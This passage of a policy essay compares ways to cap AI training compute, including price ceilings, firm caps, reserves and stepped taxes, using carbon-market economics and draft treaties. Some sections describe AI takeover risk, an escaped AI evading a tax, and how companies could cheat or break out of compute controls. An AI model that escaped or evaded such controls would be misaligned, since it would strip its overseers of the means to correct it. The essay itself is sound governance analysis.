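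Permit sales would also raise money for safety work. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* suggests earmarking AI taxes for purposes such as safety research, as the United States uses its gasoline tax for highways. But a ceiling raises money only in years when companies exceed the cap, and a research programme needs funding every year. Auctioning the ordinary permits would provide steadier income. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share of compute for safety research, which would supply the compute directly.

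### Why a charge can deter without compensating anyone

The charge acts before any harm is done, by changing which uses of compute are worth paying for. Letting a company pay for the right to risk a catastrophe that killed or disempowered most of humanity is therefore less absurd than it may seem, even though no sum of money could make up for one.

Suppose, for illustration, that one more unit of compute raises the chance of a disaster by one in a million, and that the regulator values avoiding the disaster at $50 trillion. The expected harm of the unit is then $50 million. A company that has to pay $50 million for the unit will use it only if it is worth more than that, so only uses worth more than their expected harm will go ahead, whatever the government does with the money.

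The company has to pay in advance, whether or not anything goes wrong. The threat of a lawsuit after a disaster would deter it much less, even if the courts were still functioning. For a company with $500 billion to lose, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it all is an expected penalty of only $500,000, a hundredth of the expected harm.

Faivre and Cen distinguish three purposes of an AI tax: correcting harmful behaviour, redistributing costs and gains, and paying for oversight. A charge for extra compute could help correct behaviour and pay for oversight, but it could not compensate for a catastrophe. Faivre and Cen also doubt that taxes suit violations of rights, such as privacy loss and discrimination. Someone who thinks that nobody may expose others to a risk of death without their consent could count catastrophic risk as such a violation, and an efficient price would not answer that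 objection.

The argument works only if the price reflects the expected harm. If the true chance in the example is one in 100,000, each unit does $500 million of expected harm. A charge of $50 million then allows every use worth between $50 million and $500 million, even though each is expected to do more harm than good. Underestimating the loss tenfold has the same effect. If the regulator thinks no finite sum can represent human extinction, the calculation gives no finite price.

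### How the escape price changes the instrument

In the earlier example, one more unit of compute is worth X − E million dollars to companies that already use E units, and X may be 80, 100 or 120. With a cap of 50 units, the fiftieth unit is worth $30 million, $50 million or $70 million. If the escape price is $20 million per unit, companies exceed the cap in every case and use 60, 80 or 100 units, as they would under a tax of the same amount. If the escape price is $80 million, they never exceed the cap. Only an escape price between $30 million and $70 million makes the policy a cap in some cases and a charge in others.

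Jacoby and Ellerman call a safety valve "pure" if its price is near or slightly above the expected cost of meeting the cap, so that companies use it a little less than half the time. The American acid rain programme was at the high end of the price range. It charged $2,000 for each ton of sulphur dioxide above a company's permits, so far above expected costs that companies were unlikely ever to choose it. Denmark's $5 carbon charge was at the low end. Morgenstern thinks that a safety valve should reflect what society is willing to pay for a reduction, and that the acid rain charge was instead a punishment.

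A strict cap with a low escape price is also politically awkward. Some critics of the Kyoto proposals suspected that governments would start with a low price and then raise it quickly until emissions met the target. Environmental groups instead suspected that the valve was meant to loosen the target. Jacoby and Ellerman expected years of conflict over a target that was never met, and thought governments would eventually be more likely to abandon the price than the target.

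Environmental groups also feared that a price ceiling would weaken the incentive to invent cleaner technology. For compute, a weaker incentive to innovate may be an advantage, because a tight cap encourages companies to find better algorithms, which make every permitted unit of compute more powerful.

For carbon, Jacoby and Ellerman thought that companies could get much of the same flexibility by saving unused permits for years when permits were expensive, and that a valve was mainly useful at the start, before companies had built up savings. Saving is riskier with compute. The year in which a ton of carbon is emitted matters little, but a company that saved its compute permits for five years could use them all at once on a burst of research.

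If companies can trade permits between two countries, the lower escape price applies in both, because anyone can buy permits in the cheaper country and sell them in the other. An American ceiling of $60 million would be pointless if China sold unlimited permits for $10 million and American companies could use them. Jacoby and Ellerman thought that agreeing on a common escape price would be no easier than agreeing on a global carbon tax.

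### Whether the carbon argument carries over

The climate case for a price ceiling depends on marginal damage hardly changing within a year. According to Pizer, the world emitted about 10 billion tons of carbon in 1995 into an atmosphere that already held 760 billion, so even a large overshoot in one year would barely have changed the total.

AI research also builds up a stock, since each year's experiments leave behind better algorithms and models. But the stock is young and growing very fast. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples every year, so each year's use is three times that of all earlier years combined. Compute would become more like carbon only after a cap had held it nearly level for many years. Until then, one year's overshoot could change the danger substantially.

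Jacoby and Ellerman made their exception for a nearby threshold, but added that there was no evidence the climate was approaching one. Nobody can say the same about AI with much confidence. Pizer's damage curve has no threshold, though he notes that uncertainty about where a threshold lies would smooth out the expected harm. His later paper, *Climate Change Catastrophes*, found no large advantage for quantity limits on carbon even with catastrophic thresholds. Calero would use taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as job losses, and hard caps for catastrophic risks.

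Setting a single price also means treating every unit as equally harmful. As James Lester observes in a comment on *Data Taxation*, a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the damage of one, but the first company to train a more powerful kind of model adds more risk than the companies that follow. With a single price, the leader would pay too little or the followers too much. Risk-weighted permits could reduce the problem. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes a tradable cap on high-stakes training in which developers with weaker safeguards need more permits for the same compute. If this system had a price ceiling, those developers would also pay more for each extra unit of compute, but the regulator would have to judge the risk of each run.

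Even flat marginal damage may not justify a price ceiling. Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, show that a cap can beat a tax on carbon even when the damage curve is almost flat, because new technology lasts. An invention that makes it cheaper to cut emissions this year will also reduce emissions in later years. The atmosphere will then contain less carbon, so a ton emitted today will do less harm. The cost of cutting and the harm from emitting therefore fall together, and a fixed tax makes companies cut too much. A setback raises both, and companies then cut too little.

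A breakthrough can directly raise both the value and the danger of a unit of compute. Suppose that in the worked example each unit does 50 of harm, however many units companies use. If a breakthrough raises X from 100 to 120 and leaves the harm unchanged, the best quantity is 70, and a price ceiling of 50 produces it. If the breakthrough also raises the harm of each unit to 70, the best quantity is 50, which a plain cap of 50 would deliver. The price ceiling would still let companies use 70 units, at a loss of $200 million. If the harm rose only to 60, the ceiling and the plain cap would do equally badly.

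The regulator could raise the escape price after a breakthrough, if it noticed in time. But companies would no longer know in advance the most a unit of compute could cost them, and that certainty is a large part of the case for a ceiling.

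## The case for a compute cap with no escape price

A firm cap limits how much compute companies can use, which matters more to people who fear a catastrophe from AI than limiting its price, as a price ceiling does. Some environmentalists also preferred a firm cap for carbon emissions. In *What is the "safety valve"?*, a post for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, MacLeod wrote that "a safety valve destroys the cap." MacLeod argued that if companies can always buy more permits, nobody can be sure that emissions will fall far enough to avoid the worst of global warming.

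For carbon, this criticism is probably too strong. One year's extra emissions change the danger very little, and a regulator that adds a price ceiling can tighten the cap to compensate. The criticism is more persuasive for compute because of several features of the danger.

### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, has produced one of the most detailed proposals for a firm limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a full draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. Like Miotti's earlier treaty, it limits single training runs and bans any above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with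 more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.

Under the draft, developers cannot pay to exceed the limit. A new technical body may authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety tests, self-driving cars or medicine, but the United States or China can veto its decisions. A medical project could therefore get an exception that a chatbot company could not buy. Companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centres because the draft does not cap the world's total compute.

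Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore treat FLOP as the best available proxy, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

### A jump in harm

In the worked example, a cap of 50 units with a price ceiling of $60 million lets companies use 60 units when compute is most valuable. The ten extra units are worth $100 million more than the ordinary harm they do. Suppose using more than 55 units also triggers a disaster. If the disaster costs more than $100 million, companies should have stayed at 50. If it costs $50 trillion, as in the earlier illustration, a firm cap is better even if the ten units have only a three-in-a-million chance of causing it.

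A defender of price ceilings can reply that the regulator should add this expected harm to the escape price. That would add about $15 million to the price of each of the ten units if the chance of harm is three in a million, but $5 billion if it is one in 1,000. Probably no company would pay the larger amount, so the ceiling would in effect be a firm cap. A regulator who can't tell which chance is closer to the truth has no basis for choosing a price.

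Calero also sees a practical problem with using a charge to prevent training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A government can simply forbid such runs, but to prevent them all with a charge, it has to guess what the most eager developer would pay. A charge that is too low stops hardly anyone, and one high enough to stop everyone no longer offers the flexibility that made a charge attractive.

The obvious objection to a firm cap is that it can be far too strict. Pizer's strict carbon cap lost more than $3 trillion without a price ceiling, and Calero warns that too tight a compute cap could devastate the industry. When harm rises smoothly, a policy that is much too strict can be as bad as one that is much too lax. In the worked example, before any disaster is added, a cap of 30 units would lose $467 million on average, the same as a cap of 50 with a badly chosen price ceiling of $30 million.

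The case for a firm cap therefore depends on a limit that is too high doing far more harm than one that is too low. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. But they think a limit that was too high could kill everyone, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies a halt. However, that figure covers AI development as a whole. A decision about an escape price depends on how much risk the extra compute would add, which could be most of the 10 per cent or almost none of it.

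### Harm that a later cap cannot undo

A government that allows too much carbon one year can allow less the next, and the atmosphere ends up in much the same state. *Managing Allowance Prices in a Cap-and-Trade Program* (Elmendorf 2010) describes climate programmes in which firms could borrow permits from future years, because the total over the whole period was what mattered.

A model trained in one year can still be used in later years. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They had released the weights of many of them, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can copy. Scher and colleagues concluded that governments could not stop people from using those models, so for existing models their draft limits only further training, to 10²³ FLOP. If a future model were dangerous just to run, governments would have to police its use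 as well as the training of new models. A future model that could do AI research might also find algorithms that made up for a shortage of chips.

Scher and colleagues distinguish an AI takeover from other AI risks, such as mass unemployment or cyberattacks, which humanity could probably survive. If an AI permanently took power from humans, nobody could correct the mistake. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that a similar record would not be good enough for superintelligence, because a single failure anywhere could be fatal. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

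Even with a warning, a regulator might find it hard to tighten a cap that had a price ceiling. Murray, Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*, consider firms that expect a tighter cap and buy extra permits at the escape price beforehand. If companies could save compute permits, announcing a stricter cap after an accident might cause a rush to buy them.

A firm cap keeps more choices open. The government can raise it next year if the danger turns out to be small, but it can't recall a model that people have already copied. However, a cap can also do permanent harm. If it delays a medical treatment by five years, raising the cap later won't help the patients who died in the meantime. Irreversibility therefore favours a firm cap only if the worst outcome of extra compute is bad enough and likely enough to outweigh such losses.

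### Who would buy the extra compute

An escape price lets any developer willing to pay it buy extra compute, and, as Calero warned, the highest bidders may be the most dangerous. This is partly because carelessness can raise a bid. Suppose a careless developer puts a whole unit of compute into improving a product and earns $90 million from it. A careful developer that uses a third of the unit for safety tests earns only $60 million. At an escape price of $75 million, only the careless developer would buy the unit.

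Optimism has a similar effect. Two developers might each stand to earn $300 million from an extra training run and to lose $500 billion, their entire value, in a catastrophe. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000, it expects to lose $500 million and would not do the run even if permission were free. If the other puts it at one in 10,000, it expects to lose $50 million and would pay up to $250 million for permission. Even if developers judge the risk correctly on average, the buyers will tend to be those who underestimate it.

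This argument is strongest when developers can't trade their allotments. Under a limit on each run or each company, an escape price lets the most eager developers exceed it while the others stay within it. In a permit market, those developers would outbid the others for ordinary permits anyway, so the argument counts against trading as well as against a price ceiling. The ceiling still makes the problem somewhat worse, because it holds down the permit price and lets every company, including the riskiest, use more compute.

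There seems to be no direct evidence on whether the AI companies that value compute most are the least careful. A rich company may be able to outbid its rivals and also afford a better safety team.

### Charges that come too late

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Brian Slesinsky's proposal for a small tax on each request that software sends to a language model. Slesinsky hoped the tax would discourage people from leaving models running unsupervised in a loop. Mowshowitz replied that "a tax won't help" when a system is rapidly getting out of control. An AI that has escaped its developers has no reason to pay, and it could do its damage long before the tax authorities noticed the unpaid tax.

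The same objection applies to any charge that is due after the compute has been used. In the simplest version of Roberts and Spence's scheme, the regulator settles accounts at the end of the year, when a dangerous run may have been over for months. Requiring payment before a run starts would remove much of the problem. Mowshowitz preferred a tax on training runs to one on requests, ideally with a rate that rises steeply with the size of the run, because large runs are easier to detect and pose the greatest danger. A steep fee of this kind could serve as an escape price if developers paid it in advance, so Mowshowitz's objection is to a tax that falls on requests and comes too late.

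A firm cap would also act too late if its only sanction were a fine, so its advocates want physical control over the chips. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors approve a monitored run before it starts, and the technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent training beyond a critical amount of compute. Governments would either keep the necessary hardware from developers or control how large data centres operate.

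### One country's escape price

A government could keep another country's cheaper permits out of its own market, but that would not protect its people from a dangerous model trained abroad with those permits. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China that left other countries free to continue might gain a couple of years. When one country sells extra compute, the others get less safety from their own restraint.

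An escape price also does little to deter a government with its own AI project. If the project pays the national treasury, the government is paying itself. Paying an international fund would be a real cost, but a rich state that thought it was close to a decisive lead might still decide it was worth the money.

A ban is also easier to police. Under MIRI's draft, governments would treat an unauthorised run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. They could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facility. If states could sell exemptions, inspectors who discovered such a run would first have to check whether the developer had paid enough for one.

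According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, the head of the technical body can adjust the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. This power applies only when inaction would be dangerous, so it is mainly a way to tighten the limit quickly. A state that finds the limit intolerable can withdraw after a year's notice, during which the others may make sure it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

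A firm cap doesn't solve the problem of countries that never join. Mowshowitz expected tax havens to sell untaxed AI services, and a country willing to do that might also be willing to host banned training runs. A firm cap needs at least as much international enforcement as an escape price does.

### A floor without a ceiling

A regulator can add a price floor to a firm cap. The floor restrains compute use further when restraint is cheap, but the regulator still never sells permits beyond the cap, however expensive they become. In the worked example, adding a floor of $40 million to the cap of 50 units halved the average loss.

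Burtraw, Palmer and Kahn, who made the case for a price floor, also wanted a ceiling. They objected to a ceiling on its own because it allows more emissions when cuts are expensive without requiring fewer when cuts are cheap. Burtraw and Palmer's *Dynamic Adjustment to Incentive-Based Environmental Policy to Improve Efficiency and Performance* explains why a ceiling alone also discourages investment in clean power. Clean plants earn most when permits are expensive, because their polluting competitors have to buy permits and electricity prices rise. A ceiling limits those profits. In the paper's simulations, adding a floor brought investment and emissions back to roughly where they would have been with neither a floor nor a ceiling.

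But Burtraw and Palmer also found that a price ceiling alone left society better off than a plain cap, and a ceiling with a floor did better still. Their results support adding a floor, but the case for removing the ceiling needs a separate argument about catastrophe.

A floor would matter most if demand for compute fell below the cap. Suppose X drops to 45 in the worked example, so companies would use only 45 units even if permits were free. A plain cap of 50 would then have no effect, and permits would be worthless. A floor of $40 million would cut use to 5 units. The best quantity is 22.5, so the floor is much too strict, but it still reduces the loss from $506 million under the plain cap to $306 million. Washington State's carbon programme offers a milder model. *Comments on the proposed WAC 173-446* (Burtraw and Shobe, 2022) describes a reserve that automatically reduces the supply of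 permits when the price is lower than the regulator initially expected.

Whether the extra restraint is worthwhile depends on why demand has fallen. If it fell because AI disappointed customers, compute is probably less dangerous too, and the floor prevents useful work for little gain in safety. If it fell because better algorithms let companies do more with each unit of compute, each unit is more dangerous and a tighter limit makes sense.

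The regulator would also have to stop companies from saving permits, for example by making unused permits expire at the end of the year. Elmendorf reports that if companies can save permits, a price floor probably doesn't reduce total emissions over the life of a carbon programme. Companies cut more in the early years, keep the permits they didn't need and use them later.

### What builds up behind a cap

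A firm cap becomes harder to maintain as technology improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, in a little over six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the capability that now takes 10²⁷. Monitoring would get harder just as quickly, because a job that needs 16 chips today would need less than one after three years. Eventually, governments would have to worry about home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress would.

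A firm cap also increases the reward for cheating. Under a price ceiling, a company that breaks the rules saves at most the escape price on each unit, because it could have bought the unit legally at that price. A firm cap puts no limit on the saving. If X rose to 300 in the worked example, a permit would be worth $250 million under a firm cap of 50 units, compared with $60 million under the ceiling.

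Advocates of a firm cap don't regard an escape price as a remedy, because it relieves the pressure by letting companies build the systems the cap is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues would restrict research instead. Their draft would control or ban work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for powerful general-purpose AI. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list. They believe inspectors could monitor the research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and Calero expects such restrictions to require a lot of enforcement and to be very costly.

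The build-up might also slow without them. Chip makers learn by producing in large volumes, so Calero suggests that several years of weaker demand could make hardware improve more slowly. But demand might not weaken if companies are still short of chips to run their existing models.

Even with research under control, the chips would remain. A state that abandoned MIRI's agreement could use them to start a large training run before others could stop it. If the chips and their supply chain were decommissioned, starting such a run might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep them so that people could go on using today's AI. They are optimistic that inspections and a willingness to use force would deter a breakout. They also accept that world leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building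 superintelligence themselves.

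## The case for a limited reserve and layered limits

A regulator could also let a compute cap rise by a fixed amount and no further. People who take this middle view accept that the regulator may set the cap too low, but they want to know in advance the most compute that companies could use. For carbon, Murray and colleagues proposed a reserve with a fixed number of extra permits. Nobody seems to have designed one for compute. The closest proposal, which Calero published in June 2026, gives each company a priced margin below a hard limit.

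### How a reserve changes the supply of permits

On a graph with the number of permits along the bottom and the price up the side, the supply of permits under a firm cap is a vertical line, because the number stays the same at any price. Under an open price ceiling, the line rises to the escape price and then runs flat without end. Under a reserve, it rises to the escape price, runs flat for as many permits as the reserve holds, and then turns vertical again.

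Hasegawa and Salant (2015), in *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, write the rule as a formula. Let p be the market price, c the escape price, G the number of extra permits released and M the size of the reserve:

G = 0, if p is less than c

G is between 0 and M, if p equals c

G = M, if p is greater than c

The last line distinguishes a reserve from an open ceiling. Once the extra permits run out, companies that want more have to outbid each other, which pushes the price above the escape price. The policy is a firm cap if M is zero and an open ceiling if M is unlimited.

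In the worked example, the cap is 50 units and the next unit is worth X − E million dollars to companies that already use E units. A reserve would offer 5 more units at an escape price of $60 million each. When X is 80 or 100, permits trade at $30 million or $50 million and the reserve stays closed. When X is 120, the next unit at the cap is worth $70 million, so companies buy all 5 extra permits, use 55 units and bid the price up to $65 million.

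| Policy | Use if X = 80 | Use if X = 100 | Use if X = 120 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm cap of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Firm cap of 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 91.7 |
| Cap of 50, reserve of 5 at 60 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 41.7 |
| Cap of 50, floor of 40, reserve of 5 at 60 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 8.3 |
| Cap of 50, floor of 40, open ceiling of 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 |

These losses don't include harm from a disaster. If using more than 55 units triggers one, as in the earlier illustration, a disaster occurs under the open ceiling when X is 120, but not under the reserve. A firm cap of 55 is as safe as the reserve, but it allows too much compute when X is 80 or 100. With a price floor added, the reserve has only slightly higher losses of this kind than the open ceiling.

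If the disaster begins at 53 units instead, using the whole reserve leads to it too. A regulator should therefore treat the cap plus the reserve as its real limit, and ask whether it could accept companies using that full amount.

A reserve also lowers the permit price only slightly in extreme cases. If X rises to 300, the price is $245 million with the reserve and $250 million without it.

### Why some opponents of a price ceiling accepted a reserve

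In October 1997, seventeen environmental groups wrote to the American president to oppose a safety valve in the Kyoto Protocol. By 2008, leading groups, including some of the seventeen, supported a Senate climate bill that contained a reserve. Murray and colleagues took this as a sign that a reserve could win over both people who wanted a firm limit on emissions and companies that worried about cost. The groups may have backed the bill for other reasons, but they evidently didn't consider the reserve reason enough to oppose it.

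Murray and colleagues also had an economic reason for letting the price rise above the escape price. If companies learn that the government will probably tighten the cap in a few years, and they can save permits, today's permits become more valuable, so the price rises and companies start cutting back early. This happened in the American market for sulphur dioxide permits, where prices began to climb in 2004, when debate started over a tighter limit that would not take effect until 2010. Under an open ceiling, companies would instead stock up on permits at the escape price. A reserve limits how many they can buy.

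Large stocks of saved permits can delay the effect of a tighter cap for a long time. A relatively tough carbon target might cut emissions by 10 to 20 per cent in a decade, so companies that had saved one year's worth of permits could put off the cut for five to ten years. A compute regulator may well forbid saving altogether. It would then lose the early warning that a rising price gives, but would have less reason to fear stockpiling.

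### Choosing the size and the escape price

Murray and colleagues suggest a reserve of 10 to 20 per cent of the annual cap. In principle, the escape price should reflect the harm from another ton, but they expect politicians to pick a price that seems bearable, or one at the top of the range of model predictions. To size the reserve, analysts estimate how much companies would emit at the escape price under many different assumptions. The amount by which those estimates exceed the cap is the number of extra permits the regulator might need. A lower escape price requires a larger reserve, because more events would push the market up to it.

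The argument against limiting the reserve to a fixed number of permits is that it raises costs. Hasegawa and Salant describe simulations by Harrison Fell and colleagues in which an unlimited supply of extra permits achieved the same expected emissions at lower cost than a limited one. However, Khezr and MacKenzie's *Permit Market Auctions with Allowance Reserves* reports that, in the same research, each increase in the reserve saved less than the one before. A modest reserve may therefore achieve a good part of the savings.

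A limited reserve is much less likely to last if demand for compute grows as fast as some forecasts suggest. Suppose a cap holds compute at 100 units while companies would otherwise quadruple their use to 400. A reserve of permits for another 20 units would cover a fifteenth of the gap. Companies would use it up at once, leaving a firm cap of 120. A reserve of that size makes more sense if the cap itself rises each year along a planned path, so that the reserve only has to cover errors in the plan.

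### Borrowing from later years

The extra permits can come from two places. The regulator can take them from future years' caps and return any that nobody buys, which keeps total emissions over the programme's life the same. Or it can create a separate pool of permits and cancel any that nobody buys. Total emissions then lie between the sum of the caps and that sum plus all the reserves. Murray and colleagues mention mixtures of the two, and a regulator with a price floor could also stock the reserve with permits that went unsold in earlier years.

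Borrowing suits carbon because the damage depends mainly on total emissions. But if a developer uses 10 borrowed units of compute in the first year to train a dangerous model, giving up 10 units in the fifth year doesn't remove the model. If the model causes a catastrophe in the second year, there may be nobody left to enforce the reduction. The extra compute also comes at a worse time, because safety researchers will probably know less in the first year than in the fifth.

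Repayment would still slow progress later on, provided the government collected the debt even when companies asked it not to. If algorithms keep improving at the pace of recent years, a unit of compute in the fifth year will do about forty times as much as a unit in the first, so a company that borrows 10 early units and repays 10 late ones gives up far more research than it gains. But repayment offers no protection if companies have already used the borrowed compute to cross a threshold.

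The regulator should therefore lower the starting cap and hold the withheld permits in a separate compute reserve. In the worked example, it would issue 50 permits and hold 5 back, instead of issuing 55 and borrowing 5 more from next year.

### The run on a reserve

Traders who expect a reserve to run out have a reason to buy it up early. Economists first worked this out for gold. As Paul Krugman recalled in Slate (1997), Dale Henderson and Stephen Salant of the Federal Reserve showed in the 1970s that a government holding down a price by selling from a stockpile can lose all of it almost instantly. Their analysis became the basis of the standard model of currency crises.

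Salant (1980), in *The Vulnerability of Price Stabilization Schemes to Speculative Attack*, explains the logic. Suppose a government sells a commodity at $60 from a limited stock, and the price would jump to $80 as soon as the stock ran out. Anyone who bought just before the jump would make $20. Traders who foresee this buy earlier, and others try to buy before them, so the rush comes while the government still has a sizeable stock. The traders can then take all of it and sell it off gradually, and the price rises smoothly from $60 instead of jumping.

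A bigger stockpile delays a speculative attack but doesn't prevent it. Salant also modelled a stock of grain replenished by random harvests. Even if harvests match consumption on average, a run of bad ones will almost certainly trigger an attack eventually, however large the initial stock.

Permit markets are even more prone to this, according to *Cap-and-Trade Programs under Delayed Compliance* (Hasegawa and Salant, 2012). Firms usually have to hand in their permits only at the end of a one- to three-year period, so nobody needs to buy from the reserve before then. Suppose firms expect permits to be worth $62 million each at the end of December, even with the whole reserve on the market. At 5 per cent interest, a permit is then worth $60 million in early May. If the escape price is $60 million, the reserve sells nothing until early May and then sells out in one day.

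In that model, where everyone knows the future, the run does no harm, because companies would have needed the permits by December anyway and total use can't exceed the cap plus the reserve. A run can do harm when expectations are mistaken. Stocking (2010), in *Unintended Consequences of Price Controls*, gives an example in which a false report of high costs leads firms to buy 100 million reserve permits at $30 each. The permits stay in circulation after the error is discovered, so the market has more than it needs. A false rumour of a breakthrough could loosen a limit on compute in the same way, even though no one needed the extra permits.

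Stocking also shows that firms might empty a reserve to bring the permit price down. Suppose a government auctions 5 billion permits to firms that would emit 5.1 billion tons if permits were free, and the market price is $20. The firms expect to spend $100 billion. If together they buy another 100 million permits from the reserve at $30, they spend $3 billion, permits are no longer scarce and the price of the other 5 billion falls to zero. Thousands of small firms would find this hard to organise. In a compute market with a few large buyers, a company that expected to buy 40 per cent of the permits could pay the $3 billion alone and still save almost $40 billion. A price floor would reduce the gain by keeping the price above zero.

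Khezr and MacKenzie find that companies may also have the opposite incentive, to keep the reserve closed. They model an auction in which bids above a trigger price open the reserve. Suppose each permit is worth $70 million to companies. Buying 55 permits at the escape price of $60 million each leaves them a profit of $550 million, while buying 50 at $55 million each leaves them $750 million, so they would rather bid low. In the model, the reserve either stays untouched or sells out. Companies triggered the reserve in the north-eastern American carbon market in 2014 and 2015, and it sold out both times. Khezr and MacKenzie count a closed reserve as a failure to contain costs, but for compute it would mean that companies had stayed within the original cap.

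### Ways to prevent a run

One American bill would have made the extra permits valid only in the year of sale. This is a weak remedy if companies can save ordinary permits, because they can use the extra ones now and keep the ordinary ones for later. The bill would also have let companies buy extra permits only during one month a year, when they settled their accounts. Murray and colleagues explain that Congress could then debate a tighter cap in the other eleven months without setting off a rush to buy, if it finished before the sales month. A false rumour would probably also have died down by the end of the year.

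For compute, a yearly sale window conflicts with the need to control dangerous uses before they start. If companies must hold permits before they use any compute, a sale in December comes too late for most of the year's work. Several smaller sales during the year would be a compromise. Hasegawa and Salant find that a run on the reserve can still happen when firms must always hold enough permits, though it comes later.

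Murray and colleagues prefer to auction the reserve, with the escape price as the minimum bid. If traders expect permits to be worth $80 million, they bid the price up towards $80 million, so nobody makes an easy profit by buying first. The reserve may still sell out, but the government receives the extra money.

The government could also issue options, which give the holder the right to buy an extra permit at the escape price when accounts are due. *Cap-and-Trade Properties under Different Scheme Designs* (Grüll and Taschini, 2009) shows that a reserve or a price collar amounts to an ordinary cap with options attached. If each ordinary permit came with a fraction of an option, companies would have no reason to race for the reserve, because they would already know who was entitled to it. The holders would keep any difference between the market price and the escape price, so companies would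 lobby hard for a large share of the options.

### Calero's three layers

Calero avoids traded permits because a FLOP that a leading developer uses for research is more dangerous than one that a start-up uses. Calero would instead put three limits on each company, but only if evidence of serious danger made a slowdown necessary.

The main limit, and the layer intended for catastrophic risks, is a hard cap on the compute a company may use for research and development in a year. Calero targets research because most new algorithms come from it and because final training runs account for only about a tenth of research compute. The one-tenth figure is a single estimate for one company in one year.

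Just below the cap, a progressive tax makes each additional block of compute more expensive than the last. It applies only above a certain level, so small companies pay nothing. Calero intends it to address harms that grow gradually and to relieve some of the pressure that a fixed limit creates.

The third layer is a separate cap on any single training run. Without it, a company could put its whole yearly allotment into one model. The cap takes effect at once, while limits on research slow progress only over the medium to long term. It is also a backstop against cheating, because one huge run is harder to disguise than many small experiments.

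Calero wants officials to be able to adjust all three so that AI development moves slowly through the period when preparation helps most, when AI systems resemble dangerous ones closely enough for researchers to learn from them. Nobody knows exactly when that period begins, so the caps might rise at a rate that officials could change, and companies might earn higher caps by showing that they can manage the risk. For mass unemployment, Calero instead proposes a tax on the use of the most capable systems.

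*Keep the Future Human* combines its cap on training compute with a limit on the rate of computation, and puts no price on either.

### A stepped price without trading

Suppose each company may use 60 units of research compute a year tax-free. It pays $20 million for each of the next 20 units, $50 million for each of the 10 after that and $120 million for each of the last 10. The law forbids using more than 100 units. A company that values each extra unit at $80 million would stop at 90.

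This schedule looks much like the version of Roberts and Spence's scheme with several types of permit, where the price also rises in steps. The 60 tax-free units act as the cap, and the 40 taxed units act as a reserve that the government sells in three blocks. But here each company faces its own schedule and can't hoard or resell unused units, so traders can't start a run on the reserve. A company that expected a lower cap next year could still bring its experiments forward.

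As in Weitzman's scheme, without trading, a unit can stay with one company when another values it more. That would be wasteful for carbon, but for AI, charging the heaviest user more may make sense if the company with the most compute is the most likely to cross a dangerous threshold first.

Kennedy and colleagues analysed price blocks of this kind for pollution and found that the price should rise more steeply when the regulator is less certain about costs overall, and more gently when firms differ in ways it can observe. Both conditions apply to AI companies, since nobody knows what a cap would cost them and some are far larger than others.

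A reserve limits the industry's total, but Calero's per-company caps don't. Ten companies with caps of 100 units can use 1,000 between them, and an eleventh adds another 100. A company could also split itself in two to get a second allotment, so Calero would have the regulator count related companies as one. The caps would restrain the leaders while their followers caught up, which would make some risks worse. Companies also learn from each other's published research, so Calero concedes that the whole field might need a cap too.

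Misclassification may be harder to prevent. A company could label research as customer service, and even an honest one might not know how to count synthetic data or an internal model that its accountants also use. Calero's rule is to count any compute that the company controls if its output helps research. Inspectors could roughly check the research total by subtracting the compute that serves customers from all the compute the company owns, but that doesn't help if the customer figure is false.

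The tax also becomes less effective as AI improves. In the example, if better algorithms raise the value of another unit from $80 million to $130 million, the company pays the top rate and goes on to 100 units. The hard cap stops it there, but each unit now does more research than before. To keep the limits as effective, officials would have to raise the tax and lower the cap as algorithms improved. To decide when, the AI Futures Project suggests that the government measure what the leading models can do and use the results to adjust how much compute companies must reserve for purposes other than capabilities research. It also suggests directly limiting how capable a model companies may use to automate AI research, a limit that better algorithms would not weaken in the same way.

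## The case for releasing permits on evidence of safety

Price ceilings and reserves release extra permits when compute is most valuable, which may also be when it is most dangerous. Some people would therefore give extra permits only to developers that can show they have adequate safeguards, whether or not those developers also pay for the permits. This rule should prevent the release of extra permits after a dangerous breakthrough, provided the evaluators notice the danger.

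### Risk-weighted permits

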